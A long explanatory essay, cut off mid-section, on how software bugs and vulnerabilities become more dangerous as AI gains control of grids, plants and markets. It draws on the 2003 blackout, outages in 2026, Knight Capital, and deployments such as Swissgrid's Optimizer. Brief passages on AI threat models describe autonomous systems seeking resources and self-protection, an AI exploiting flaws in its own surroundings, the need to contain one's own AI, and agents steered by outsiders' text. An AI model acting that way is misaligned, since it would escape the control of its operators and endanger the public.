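# Why exploitable software flaws become far more dangerous once AI systems run critical infrastructure

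## What is the argument, and where did it come from?

Software runs much of the equipment that delivers electricity and water, moves money and guides weapons, and large software nearly always contains mistakes. Since the early 2010s, several AI researchers have argued that those mistakes become far more dangerous once AI systems run that equipment. *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an introductory page from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, gives the shortest version of the argument. It says that a laptop that crashes or is hacked may be "little more than a minor nuisance", but far more depends on an AI system that controls a car, an aeroplane, a pacemaker, an automated trading system or a power grid.

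The comparison swaps a personal computer for a power grid and ordinary software for AI. A fault would be worse in a grid than in a laptop even if the grid ran ordinary software, so the comparison alone cannot show how much of the extra danger comes from the AI. It also groups accidental crashes with deliberate hacks.

### The terms, with a water pump as the example

A town might pump water from a well into a storage tank on a hill. A sensor measures the water level and reports it to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves, breakers and motors. The PLC starts the pump's motor when the level falls below two metres and stops it at five. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, calls this a control loop, in which a sensor measures, a controller compares the measurement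 with a target, and an actuator (here the motor) changes the process. Operational technology, or OT, means the computers and networks that run physical processes, as opposed to office systems.

A float switch hangs near the rim of the tank, wired straight to the motor's power supply. If the water reaches the switch, it cuts the power, whatever the PLC commands. The switch is a protection system, meaning separate equipment that shuts down a process when the process passes a limit. Refineries and nuclear plants have elaborate versions with their own sensors, logic and valves. According to NIST, designers historically kept protection systems physically separate from the main controls, though some newer designs let the two exchange data.

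Now suppose the PLC's programmer forgot about missing data, so the program treats a blank reading as zero. This is a bug, a mistake in software or its design that makes the software behave in a way nobody intended. When the sensor's cable corrodes, the PLC treats the tank as empty and runs the pump until the float switch cuts the power. The town wastes some electricity and a morning of an electrician's time.

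The same mistake is a vulnerability, or exploitable flaw, if someone can use it on purpose. If anyone on the town's office network can send the PLC a blank reading, then anyone on that network can start the pump at will, and the blank reading is the exploit. The security technologist Bruce Schneier makes the same distinction in *The Coming AI Hackers*. He writes that modern applications contain hundreds if not thousands of bugs, most of them so obscure that users rarely encounter them, and that vulnerabilities are the bugs an attacker can trigger deliberately to gain an advantage.

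Official usage is broader. NIST's glossary entry for *vulnerability* covers weak security procedures as well as weak code, so an unchanged factory password would count, and its entry for *threat source* includes situations that trigger a weakness by accident. By that standard, the corroded cable triggered a vulnerability too. The argument about AI depends on the narrower sense, because a corroded cable fails at random, whereas an attacker can wait for the night when the float switch is out for repair.

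Even without AI, flaws take longer to fix in a pump station than on a laptop. A laptop's owner installs an update and restarts. According to NIST, operators of industrial equipment must first test an update thoroughly and often have to plan the outage days or weeks ahead. Their components commonly stay in service for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office equipment.

An AI controller is an AI system whose outputs change the state of a machine, network, market or weapon, with or without a person approving each step. In the town's case, it might be a model that forecasts water demand and electricity prices and schedules the pump to match. It can have three levels of authority. In advisory use, the model proposes a schedule and an operator starts the pump. In supervised use, the model starts the pump while an operator watches. In closed-loop use, it acts on its own readings without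 waiting for anyone. The PLC with its two-metre rule is already a closed loop. An AI might control more equipment (a dozen pumps, say, and the valves between them) and follow a rule that nobody wrote out line by line.

### How the argument developed

The oldest part of the argument concerns speed and predates the rest by half a century. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) observed that a machine may act on incoming data faster than people can follow, so they may learn too late when to turn it off. Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at MIT and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He thought an operator needs both a working off switch and the information that it is time to use it. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning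 that production should have stopped six months earlier. The factory has no bug or intruder and does exactly what its program specifies.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro brought software flaws into the argument. Omohundro (2013), in *Today's infrastructure is vulnerable*, began with accidents. In 1996 a $500 million Ariane 5 rocket exploded shortly after take-off because its software tried to convert a 64-bit number into a 16-bit one that was too small to hold it. In 2000 a program miscalculated radiation doses for 28 patients at a cancer institute in Panama, and at least eight died from the error. Omohundro also blamed a bug for the North American blackout of 2003. He describes no attacker or AI in any of these cases. They matter to the argument because the damage depended on what the software was used for, since the Ariane conversion error would have produced only one wrong cell in a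 household spreadsheet.

Omohundro then wrote that better development and testing can help eliminate bugs, but that security breaches are harder to deal with because attackers actively look for weak points. He expected autonomous systems to join the search and perhaps to find subtler holes than people do. The post draws on his longer paper, *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2013), which gives a reason to expect this. The paper argues that military and economic pressure leads designers to build systems that act more or less rationally, and that such systems tend to protect themselves, acquire resources, replicate and become more efficient. Access to other people's computers would help with several of these goals.

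This prediction came from theory, and the post includes no measurements of what autonomous systems could find. It also reassures readers that the computers of 2013 were "mostly decoupled" from physical infrastructure, but that claim fits poorly with its own example of the blackout.

Two years later, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) introduced a vocabulary for sorting the ways an AI system can fail, dividing the problem of robustness into four parts. Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley, Daniel Dewey was then a researcher at Oxford, and Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute. Their paper was the basis for an open letter that gathered more than 8,000 signatures.

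| Area | The question | A failure at the water tank |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Did the builders build the system right? | A coding mistake keeps the motor running past five metres |
| Validity | Did they build the right system? | The program holds the level exactly as required, but switches the motor so often that it burns out |
| Security | Can outsiders manipulate it? | An intruder sends blank readings |
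| Control | If it turns out wrong, can people still correct it? | The operator sees the tank overflowing and has no command that overrides the program |

A remedy for one kind of failure can leave another untouched. Even a mathematical proof that the program stops the motor at five metres does not protect against a false water level. The rows are also linked. Russell and colleagues noted that a system's resistance to attack at its lowest level depends closely on freedom from bugs, and they expected AI to become a growing share of what attackers can target as it takes on critical roles.

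They did not conclude that security must get worse overall. Growing complexity and AI-driven attacks could weaken it, but they thought AI-assisted defence and more reliable low-level software might leave hardened systems much less vulnerable than those of 2015. They also thought cryptography suggested an advantage for the defender. Finally, they raised the possibility of attacks from "within", in which defenders must contain the AI that they installed themselves, a problem ordinary computer security seldom has to consider.

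Security specialists were reaching a similar position without reference to superintelligence. In 2016 Schneier, in *The Internet of Things Will Turn Large-Scale Hacks into Real World Disasters*, traced the growing danger of hacks to software control, interconnection and autonomy. His point about autonomy is close to Wiener's. With fewer people in the loop, an attack takes effect at once and nobody is in a position to notice that something looks wrong. On interconnection, he notes that 100 systems that all interact form about 5,000 pairs, and 300 form about 45,000. (His figure of 12.5 million for 1,000 systems is a slip; the formula *n*(*n* − 1)/2 gives about 500,000.) Schneier grants that most of these interactions will be harmless, but the number that somebody would have to check still grows roughly with the square of the number of systems.

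In Davey's *Transcript* (2017) of an interview about the book *Life 3.0*, Tegmark describes work on computers that do not crash or get hacked as a "stepping stone" toward the harder questions about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at every cognitive task. He reasons that if people cannot build a laptop that reliably does what they want, they cannot hope to build a superintelligent machine that does. People made fire and cars safer by learning from their mistakes, but Tegmark thinks that is a terrible strategy for a technology whose first serious mistake might leave no chance to correct it.

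The stepping-stone claim is only about what is necessary. A computer that never crashes and that nobody can hack could still pursue the wrong goal with perfect reliability, which is a failure of validity. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) later set a more demanding standard, presenting mathematically proved safety as the only path to controllable general AI. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes extracting what neural networks have learned into code that people can verify before they rely on it.

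By December 2025, a more modest version of this worry had become official advice. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, warns plant owners that AI makes industrial systems more complex and may open new routes for attack. It adds that tighter coupling between actions raises the risk that one failure sets off others. The agencies advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and say that large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these systems.

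### The five premises

None of these authors sets the argument out in quite this form, but together they supply its parts:

1. Large software systems contain exploitable flaws.
2. The authority that a piece of software holds limits the harm that a flaw in it can do.
3. Giving control to AI raises that limit and removes pauses in which people could step in.
4. Attackers, or the AI itself, will find the flaws.
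5. Safeguards will not catch enough of them.

The conclusion is that the kinds of software flaws that do little harm on a laptop will eventually do serious damage in an AI-controlled power grid, market or weapon.

A rough inequality shows how the parts fit together. Let *N* be the number of exploitable flaws in a system, *p* the highest chance that someone or something finds and uses any one of them, *q* the highest chance that the safeguards then fail, and *H* the greatest harm that the software's authority permits. Then:

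expected harm ≤ *N* × *p* × *q* × *H*

Premise 1 concerns *N*, premise 2 defines *H*, premise 4 concerns *p* and premise 5 concerns *q*. Under premise 3, wider authority raises *H* and the loss of a pause raises *q*. A critic can defeat the argument by showing that any one factor is small enough to offset the rest. But the factors may not be independent. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI can lose the manual skills they would need when it fails, in which case *q* rises along with *H*.

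Audits of working software can help test premise 1 if they count vulnerabilities and not just bugs, since a program with a thousand bugs may have only a handful that anyone can exploit. Audits of industrial and trading software would be more informative than audits of phone apps. Programs that have withstood years of expert attack would be evidence against the premise.

Premise 2 is close to true by definition, but it is unclear what counts as "authority". The town's PLC is only supposed to switch a motor, but if it shares a network with the equipment that doses the chlorine, an intruder may be able to reach that equipment through it. Schneier cites hospitals where attackers entered the computer networks through vulnerable medical devices. Case histories can show whether harm usually stays within what the flawed program controls or spreads to connected systems.

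To assess premise 3, we would need to know what AI controllers in real plants, exchanges and armed forces may do without approval, and how long people have between a bad command and an effect they cannot undo. We would also need to know what the AI replaced. NIST gives cycle times for control loops that range from milliseconds to minutes, and notes that automatic controllers may be necessary because people cannot reliably keep to such timing. An AI removes no human pause if it replaces a programmable logic controller (PLC) that already ran the loop automatically, but it does remove one if it replaces a dispatcher who used to check with a colleague by telephone.

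Premise 4 is a claim about the search for flaws. Relevant evidence includes how soon attackers use a flaw after it becomes known, how well AI systems find and exploit flaws in tests, and whether any AI system has exploited a flaw in its own surroundings without being told to. In a working draft on AI and security policy, ekr (2026) judges that AI models are already very effective at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities and that the situation currently favours attackers. The speed of repair also matters, because owners can run the same search and fix the flaws they find. In a plant, however, the fix may have to wait for the next planned outage.

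Incident records and live tests can help assess premise 5 by showing how often protection systems worked when needed, whether intruders who captured a controller could also disable its protection system, and how often supervisors caught a wrong command in time. The evidence also has to cover which dangerous conditions the safeguards can detect. The town's float switch responds only to high water, so even if it works every time, it won't stop an intruder who keeps the pump off until the tank runs dry.

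## How much control over power grids, industrial plants and markets does AI have today?

The three levels of authority differ in what happens if the person on duty does nothing. An advisory system's suggestion is not carried out, a supervised system's command takes effect, and a closed-loop system carries on as usual, since people normally review its work afterwards.

How a system fails also depends on the kind of AI it uses. Older machine-learning models mostly turn numbers into other numbers, such as a forecast of demand for the next 15 minutes. They tend to go wrong when a sensor gives them bad data or when conditions are unlike any in their training data. A language-model agent reads and writes text and calls other programs. It can invent facts, and outsiders can steer it with text they write. In Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, an account of a 2026 engineering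 panel, a researcher from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory warns that language models working with grid data make up categories and may ignore instructions.

### Switzerland's control energy

The clearest case of AI acting on a national grid comes from Switzerland. Supply and demand must match at every moment to keep the grid's frequency at 50 hertz, and a large deviation can damage equipment or even cause widespread blackouts. Swissgrid, the national transmission operator, owns no power plants. It pays plants, batteries and large consumers to raise or lower their output or consumption when the two sides drift apart, and the electricity it buys this way is called control energy. In its *Balancing Roadmap Switzerland* (2026), Swissgrid describes three kinds of reserve:

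| Reserve | Time to reach full power | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | 30 seconds | Each plant measures the frequency and responds by itself |
| Secondary | 5 minutes | An automatic signal from Swissgrid, updated every second |
| Tertiary | 10 minutes, after at least 2.5 minutes' notice | An order from Swissgrid, traditionally a manual one |

The two faster reserves were already automatic, but automation does not require AI. *Secondary control activation analysed and predicted with explainable AI* (2021), which covers the German market, notes that secondary reserve typically follows a standard controller, a fixed formula that responds to the imbalance as it builds up over time. Swissgrid used its AI for the slow reserve, the only one that still left room for human judgement.

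The tool, called the Optimizer, forecasts the coming imbalance and market prices, then calls on tertiary energy early so that the more expensive secondary energy stays available. Steiner writes for Swissgrid in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* that the tool "decides for itself" which control energy the grid needs, picks the cheapest offers and activates them automatically. Swissgrid describes a forecaster joined to an optimiser and does not mention a language model.

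Swissgrid's documents describe the tool's authority differently. The *Annual Report 2025* describes it as "making recommendations". Steiner's account resolves most of the conflict: the autopilot feeds its recommendations directly into operations, so they act as commands. Operators monitor the grid and regularly check the results, but they do not have to approve each activation, which makes this closed-loop use.

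The tool chooses among offers that market participants have already submitted, each between 5 and 100 megawatts and lasting 15 minutes. It does not replace the plants' own primary response. Neither Steiner nor the project page, *Optimizer Autopilot*, gives a cap on the total energy the tool may activate or explains how an operator would override it. Operators can presumably override it, since they used to do the job by hand.

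A single wrong activation would probably do little damage. The largest permitted offer, 100 megawatts, is about 3% of the 3,450 megawatts of primary reserve that continental Europe requires for 2026, and the secondary reserve would start to correct the mistake within minutes. A persistent error would be more worrying. If a bug or falsified inputs kept the forecast wrong in the same direction for an hour, the correction could tie up the reserve that Swissgrid wants to keep for emergencies. If a large power plant failed during that hour, less backup would be available.

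How the tool gained its authority may matter more than its present limits. Operators hardly used the early advisory version, partly because it took so much time, and some doubted that a machine could beat their decades of experience. Swissgrid brought in interns to help raise usage until it could remove this human bottleneck with an automated version.

Swissgrid also has a financial reason to continue. Its *Publication of the Strategic Grid 2040* (2026) partly credits the Optimizer for a fall in procurement costs from 684.5 million Swiss francs in 2024 to 462.6 million in 2025, excluding the power reserve and some shared costs. Better solar forecasts also reduced the need for control energy in 2025, so the Optimizer's share of the savings is uncertain. Swissgrid now plans to build a family of products on the tool and automate more steps.

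### Grid operators that keep the decision

The California Independent System Operator (California ISO), which manages most of the state's grid, uses a language model for a task much further from direct control of equipment. Owners of power plants and transmission lines submit requests to take equipment out of service, and staff check them because bad data can cause problems later in real-time operation. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by California ISO officials Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, describes a pilot of Genie, a tool made by the software company OATI that looks for anomalies in the requests, answers questions about procedures and recommends next steps. The officials say that operators will keep the final decision and that the AI's suggestions "will remain advisory". According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, operators tested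 each of Genie's four agents separately because they were concerned that AI systems can hallucinate, or present false information as fact.

Genie has since gone into daily use. Khuhro, an OATI executive, reports that it analyses more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes each night, before the reviewers start work. Khuhro lists "autonomous agents" among its components, meaning agents that an event can start without anyone asking a question. These agents analyse, monitor and advise, while the reviewers make the decisions.

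An AI adviser can still contribute to a mistake. A reviewer who finds 500 requests already analysed will probably look hardest at the ones Genie has flagged, so a problem that it misses may get less attention than before. When someone raised the danger of missed events at the panel, the panellists recommended comparing the AI with older methods and keeping people as a second line of defence. The human backup works only if people still check requests that the AI hasn't flagged.

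Britain is at an earlier stage. Its National Energy System Operator (NESO) is working with Tapestry, a project at Alphabet's innovation lab X, on software to improve the instructions its control room sends to power stations, wind farms and batteries. NESO's *The Volta programme* lists four deliverables for the joint "Grand Optimiser" project: an overall design, a system architecture, a development roadmap and a mock-up of the interface, none of which can dispatch a power station.

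A separate NESO project is testing whether AI can recommend schedules for generators between a day and four hours ahead. NESO's *Volta* describes how staff do this now, through a "heavily manual" process of 47 steps. NESO budgeted £1 million for the project and planned to run it from May 2025 to February 2026. In April 2026, conference slides from ERRA (2026), an association of energy regulators, still described the new dispatch system as under development, with tools to support operators' decisions. NESO's roadmap for changing its scheduling and dispatch tools runs through 2028.

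The American utility Duke Energy uses AI agents to help plan new connections to its grid. Before a power plant or data centre connects, engineers simulate its effect on the existing lines. T&D World reports that agents from Amazon Web Services (AWS) prepare the data and coordinate the studies, while conventional physics software runs the simulations and engineers make all final decisions. AWS says the agents cut data preparation from about two weeks to hours. A mistake by the agents could leave a flawed assumption in a study but would not cause an immediate outage, and engineers would have months or years to catch it before the equipment began running.

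Texas's grid operator likewise presents machine learning as a source of recommendations for its control-room staff in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025).

In most of these cases, the AI is limited to giving advice by a working rule that a person should decide. A technical barrier is stronger. The German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-AST has designed a language-model assistant, GridCompanion, with read-only access to existing systems. An intruder who took it over could mislead an operator but could not use that connection to send commands to the grid. If an assistant can write to a control system and is merely instructed not to, an intruder may be able to ignore the instructions. Descriptions of what AI "co-pilots" do seldom specify whether the limit is a rule or a technical barrier.

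Eurelectric's *Enline* (2026), an entry on the European electricity industry association's website, describes a language-model agent that selects and runs grid studies, then presents recommendations to an operator. Operators reportedly accept 70 to 85% of them. The entry doesn't include a method for the figure, which may well come from the vendor. If it is roughly right, operators reject 15 to 30% of the agent's recommendations. Some of those may have been harmless, but a closed-loop system, which acts without human approval, would have carried out all of them.

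### Cooling systems and a distillation column

Industrial plants have older and better-defined examples of learned control. In 2016 Google used machine learning from its subsidiary DeepMind to recommend settings for the cooling equipment in its data centres. Two years later it let the system apply the settings directly. Gamble and Gao wrote for DeepMind in 2018 that every five minutes the AI took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions and chose those that would save energy within safety limits. The local control system checked each instruction against its own limits before acting on it. Operators supervised the AI and could return the plant to its ordinary rules at any time.

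Google moved beyond advice for much the same reason as Swissgrid. Its operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. Energy savings averaged about 30% after some months of use. DeepMind and Google later tested a related controller at two commercial sites outside their own data centres, and Luo and colleagues (2022) reported savings of about 9% and 13%.

In early 2022, the chemical company JSR and the automation supplier Yokogawa let an AI controller run a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points, for 35 days at a chemical plant in Japan. The controller was trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which software improves by trial and reward. Conventional automatic control had not worked on this column, so experienced staff had been adjusting the valves by hand. The controller had to keep the product within specification and the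 liquid at a safe level while making good use of waste heat. After about a year of operation, the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted it in 2023.

Yokogawa sells the technology, so its description of an AI-run chemical plant deserves some skepticism. The AI ran only one column. The customer's decision to keep using it is better evidence that the AI really controlled the column in a closed loop. That decision also means the AI took over work from people rather than from an older controller.

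These are all numerical systems that can change only a few things, such as a valve position or a temperature setting. An attacker can't manipulate a distillation controller with persuasive text, but could still falsify its sensor readings or alter the software around it, so a sensible operator would keep a protection system.

### Trading programs, learning systems and agents

Software was trading in financial markets long before the current wave of AI. Much of it follows fixed rules written by a programmer, for example to split a large order into small ones and sell them over an afternoon. A faulty program of this kind cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in 2012. A learning system instead estimates from past data where an order will get the best price, or which way a price will move, and may then trade on the estimate. A language-model agent can read news and company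 filings. It may only summarise them for a trader, or it may have access to a program that places orders.

Statistics on "AI in finance" usually mix these uses with customer service and fraud detection. The Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority surveyed nearly 120 firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) and found that 75% already used AI. About 55% of the reported uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Foundation models, which include large language models, made up 17% of uses. The survey covered insurers and banks as well as trading firms, so the 2% figure does not measure the share of trades that AI makes alone.

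Patent applications suggest growing interest in using AI for trading. The International Monetary Fund reported in October 2024 that the share of AI content in patent applications for algorithmic trading had risen from 19% in 2017 to more than 50% in every year since 2020. But firms patent many things they never use, and a patent does not show whether a person approves the trades.

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee described risks that could grow as AI use in financial markets widens. Firms that rely on similar models could take similar positions and then all sell at once. A model might also learn to make market turmoil more likely because turmoil is profitable. Either could happen without a coding mistake or an intruder, though a shared flaw could also trigger such a sell-off.

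AI removes little human review from the fastest trading, because fixed programs already act faster than a person can react. It removes more from slower decisions, such as what a fund should hold next week, which used to require an analyst to read the filings and a manager to consider them. An agent with authority to trade would bring a new weakness to these decisions, because some of what it reads comes from people who would profit from its trades.

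### How much of the premise is already true

Nobody outside the utilities has a complete count of what AI controls there. In April 2026, the consultancy Deloitte surveyed executives at 60 investor-owned American utilities and found that all were piloting or using traditional AI and 38% were piloting or using agents, according to T&D World. The most mature uses included equipment inspection, condition monitoring and outage management. The percentages combine trials with working systems and do not show how many can act without approval.

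State officials are starting to ask how utilities use AI. On 17 September 2026 New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The utilities will then report twice a year, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). The order counts software that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" as AI, so a long list would not by itself show that AI has much control. Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, has asked for a similar review that would record the level of human oversight for each system. His office knows that the state's utilities use AI, but the extent of that use is not public, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026).

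On the available evidence, AI runs some parts of critical infrastructure, but none of the cases above involves AI controlling a whole grid or chemical plant. The grid and plant systems that act without approval use numerical machine learning and can take only a narrow set of actions. The language-model agents, which outsiders can influence through text, mostly give advice. For now, the AI systems with the most physical control are usually not the ones that are easiest to manipulate through text. Operators chose this separation, and it could end quickly. Swissgrid's Optimizer, for example, went from first use to autopilot in 11 months.

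## How does a small software fault become a blackout or a market loss?

The AI systems that now run parts of grids and plants have narrow powers, but software with narrow powers has contributed to very large accidents before. Most software faults do little harm because someone notices them in time, the program can't do much, or the damage stops at one machine. At least one of those limits was missing in each of the cases below.

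Four conditions multiplied the harm in these cases. People depended on software and could not quickly tell when it had failed. Software acted fast and had wide authority. Equipment shared a load, so when one piece failed, the others had to carry more. Many sites had the same software or the same weakness. None of these cases involved an AI controller, so they give an idea of how much damage a fault can do without AI.

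### Dependence: an alarm that failed silently

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario lost power. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the blackout cost the United States $4 billion to $10 billion, and some areas had no power for four days. The blackout began in the territory of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. FirstEnergy's control room used XA/21, a General Electric (GE) program that collected readings from the grid and sounded an alarm when a line disconnected or a reading passed its limit.

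The alarm software contained a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on the timing of two processes. Suppose two processes each add one to a count of unread alarms. The first reads 7, and before it can write 8, the second also reads 7. Both then write 8, so the count is one too low. Usually one process finishes before the other starts and the count correctly reaches 9, so the program passes almost every test. Programmers usually prevent this with a lock, which makes one process wait until the other has finished.

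GE's Mike Unum told The Register that a coding error in XA/21 let two processes write to the same data at the same time, which corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an endless loop (*Tracking the Blackout bug*, 2004). The two processes had to collide within a few milliseconds, and XA/21 had run for more than three million hours at GE's customers without that happening. Engineers took about eight weeks to find the bug among roughly a million lines of code, and had to slow the system down to reproduce it. Unum doubted that more testing would have caught it.

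FirstEnergy's last valid alarm came at 14:14. At 14:41 the server running the alarm program failed, and its software, including the stalled alarm program, moved automatically to a backup server. The backup failed 13 minutes later. Computer staff restarted the main server by 15:08 and saw that all the expected processes were running. They did not ask the operators whether the alarms were back, and the alarm program was still frozen.

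XA/21 had no alarm to warn operators that its alarm system had failed, so they took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility, American Electric Power, telephoned about a line that had briefly disconnected. The operators had no alarm for it and set the report aside. They responded in much the same way when the utility called again at 15:19. Yet most of FirstEnergy's monitoring system still worked and kept sending correct readings to neighbouring utilities.

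This complicates the premise that a program's authority limits the harm it can do. The alarm program only gave people information, as California's Genie does when it flags a problem in an outage request. It could not open a switch or start a generator. An estimate of *H*, the greatest harm that a flaw can cause, therefore has to include the harm from what people fail to do while the software is silent or wrong.

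### Did the bug cause the blackout?

Omohundro called the race condition the cause of the blackout, which is a common way to tell the story. The Task Force found four groups of causes:

- FirstEnergy and its regional reliability council did not understand how weak the grid around Cleveland and Akron was.
- FirstEnergy did not recognise that its grid was deteriorating.
- FirstEnergy let trees grow too close to its lines.
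- The organisations that oversaw the regional grid did not give effective help.

The bug was only part of the reason FirstEnergy failed to recognise the danger. The company also had no backup tool for monitoring its grid and no procedure to make sure operators knew when their tools had stopped working. The regional coordinator had software trouble too: its program for estimating the state of the grid lacked current data on a line outside FirstEnergy's territory. The coordinator could not fully identify the danger to FirstEnergy's grid until 16:04, about two minutes before the blackout became unstoppable.

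The timing is also evidence that the bug was not the only cause. At 15:05, almost an hour after the alarms had stopped, the grid was still within its limits and could have withstood any one of more than 800 different equipment failures. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major lines failed because each touched an overgrown tree. NERC, the industry's reliability body, judged in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) that each of the causes it identified was necessary for the blackout, which does not mean that any one of them was sufficient.

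The bug mainly delayed the operators' response. About an hour passed between the first of the three line failures and the point when nobody could stop the blackout, and the operators were unaware of their situation for roughly the first 40 minutes. The Task Force calculated that the operators could have averted the blackout by cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:06. That is about 2% of the 61,800 megawatts that the blackout affected.

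Even with working alarms, FirstEnergy's operators might not have cut off customers. The company had no automatic system for doing so, and the operators had no simulator training for emergencies. NERC later ordered the company to develop a way to shed 1,500 megawatts of load within ten minutes.

### Coupling: how one failed line overloads the next

When a power line fails, the electricity it carried shifts at once to the remaining lines. Suppose three identical lines together carry 240 megawatts into a city, and each can safely carry 100.

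| Lines in service | Load on each | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80 MW | All three lines are within their limit |
| 2 | 120 MW | Both are 20% over the limit, and one soon disconnects |
| 1 | 240 MW | The last line disconnects and the city loses power |

Only the first failure needs an outside cause, such as a tree, a bug or an intruder. If the city needed only 180 megawatts, each line would carry 60, and losing one would raise the others to a safe 90. Losing one of *n* equal lines multiplies the load on each of the others by *n*/(*n* − 1). Three lines can therefore survive any single failure only if each normally runs at two-thirds of its limit or less. Engineers call this ability to survive one failure N-1 security, where N is the number of pieces of equipment.

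The longer the operator waits, the more demand has to be cut off. Right after the first failure, cutting off 40 megawatts brings the two surviving lines down to 100 megawatts each. After the second failure, the operator has to cut off 140 megawatts.

Real lines divide the load unequally and can exceed their normal rating for a while, but the numbers in Ohio were similar. The Task Force estimated that after two of the three major lines had failed, the load on the third jumped from 82% to 120% of its normal rating. About ten minutes later, it touched a tree and failed. Extra load heats a line and makes it sag, but the investigators mainly blamed the height of the trees for these three failures.

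The electricity then moved to smaller lines, and 16 of them eventually failed. By 16:05 a fourth major line, Sammis-Star, was carrying more than 120% of its rating. Its protective relay, which disconnects the line when it detects a short circuit, works by comparing voltage with current. Very low voltage and very high current are signs of a short circuit, but a severe overload can produce the same readings. The relay therefore disconnected the line as designed, although the line was sound and had not touched anything.

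Similar relays then disconnected line after line across several states. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. The software fault had delayed operators until the cascade began, and the Task Force concluded that people cannot stop such a cascade once it has started.

### Three outages in November 2026

Computer networks can fail in a similar way, with data traffic in place of electricity. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email and workplace services failed around the world. According to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026), Microsoft traced the failure to a defect that had entered its network gateway servers in July and gone unnoticed until the outage. That day, a routine switch brought extra traffic to the servers while about 14% of their capacity was already out of service for another reason.

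Losing 14% of capacity raises the load on the remaining servers by about 16%. As servers stopped responding, their traffic went to those still working, until more than 80% were unresponsive. If all the traffic had gone to the remaining fifth, each of those servers would have carried about five times its usual load. STL.News' *Three Major Outages* (2026) reports that the disruption lasted almost 24 hours.

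The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures across the United States. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilking* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the FAA's network contractor, L3Harris, later blamed two incompatible kinds of router. The company said a recent switch from copper wire to fibre had made the problem worse and that a flood of messages had overwhelmed the network. KSL's *Cause of FAA systems failure that grounded flights nationwide identified, contractor says* reports about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. That rate is modest by modern standards, but it destabilised radio and radar links at 17 of the 22 centres that direct long-distance traffic.

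The cause is still in dispute. The FAA had not confirmed L3Harris's finding when the contractor announced it on 30 November. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which made the new device, said the device had worked as configured, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop*. The failure disrupted more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers over three days.

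The FAA said in Gulf News' *First emails, then flights and banks* that some radio and radar stayed available, so controllers could still talk to and track aircraft. Officials could therefore safely keep planes on the ground. Aviation can often avoid danger by accepting delays. A grid operator has no such safe option, because cutting off some customers to save the rest of the grid may leave hospitals or people who need electric heating without power.

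On 16 November, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed payments, including some involving other banks. Two days later, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said officials had found "zero evidence" that hostile actors caused the aviation, banking and Microsoft failures, according to IBTimes UK's *Marco Rubio Says US Is 'Not Under Systemic Attack'* (2026).

Microsoft and the FAA found no sign that AI had caused their failures, although IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reported that the Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, had told Fox News that a technology contact suspected superintelligence was involved. The outages are therefore good evidence that an ordinary fault in one company's equipment can accidentally disrupt a whole country, but not that AI is already breaking infrastructure.

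### Speed and authority: 45 minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares in 2011 and 2012. One of its programs, an order router, received customers' orders, split them into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. On 1 August 2012 the router bought and sold billions of dollars of shares that nobody wanted. The firm lost more than $460 million, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). (The SEC regulates American securities markets.)

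Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. A counter originally stopped Power Peg from sending more small orders once they had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight's programmers moved the counter to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. If the old code ran, it would now keep sending orders after the customer's order was filled, but it did no harm for seven years because nothing ran it.

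In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new programme for small investors at the New York Stock Exchange. Knight's programmers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused an old flag, a yes-or-no marker attached to an order. A "yes" had started Power Peg in the old software, but in the new software it sent the order to the exchange's programme. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no rule requiring it.

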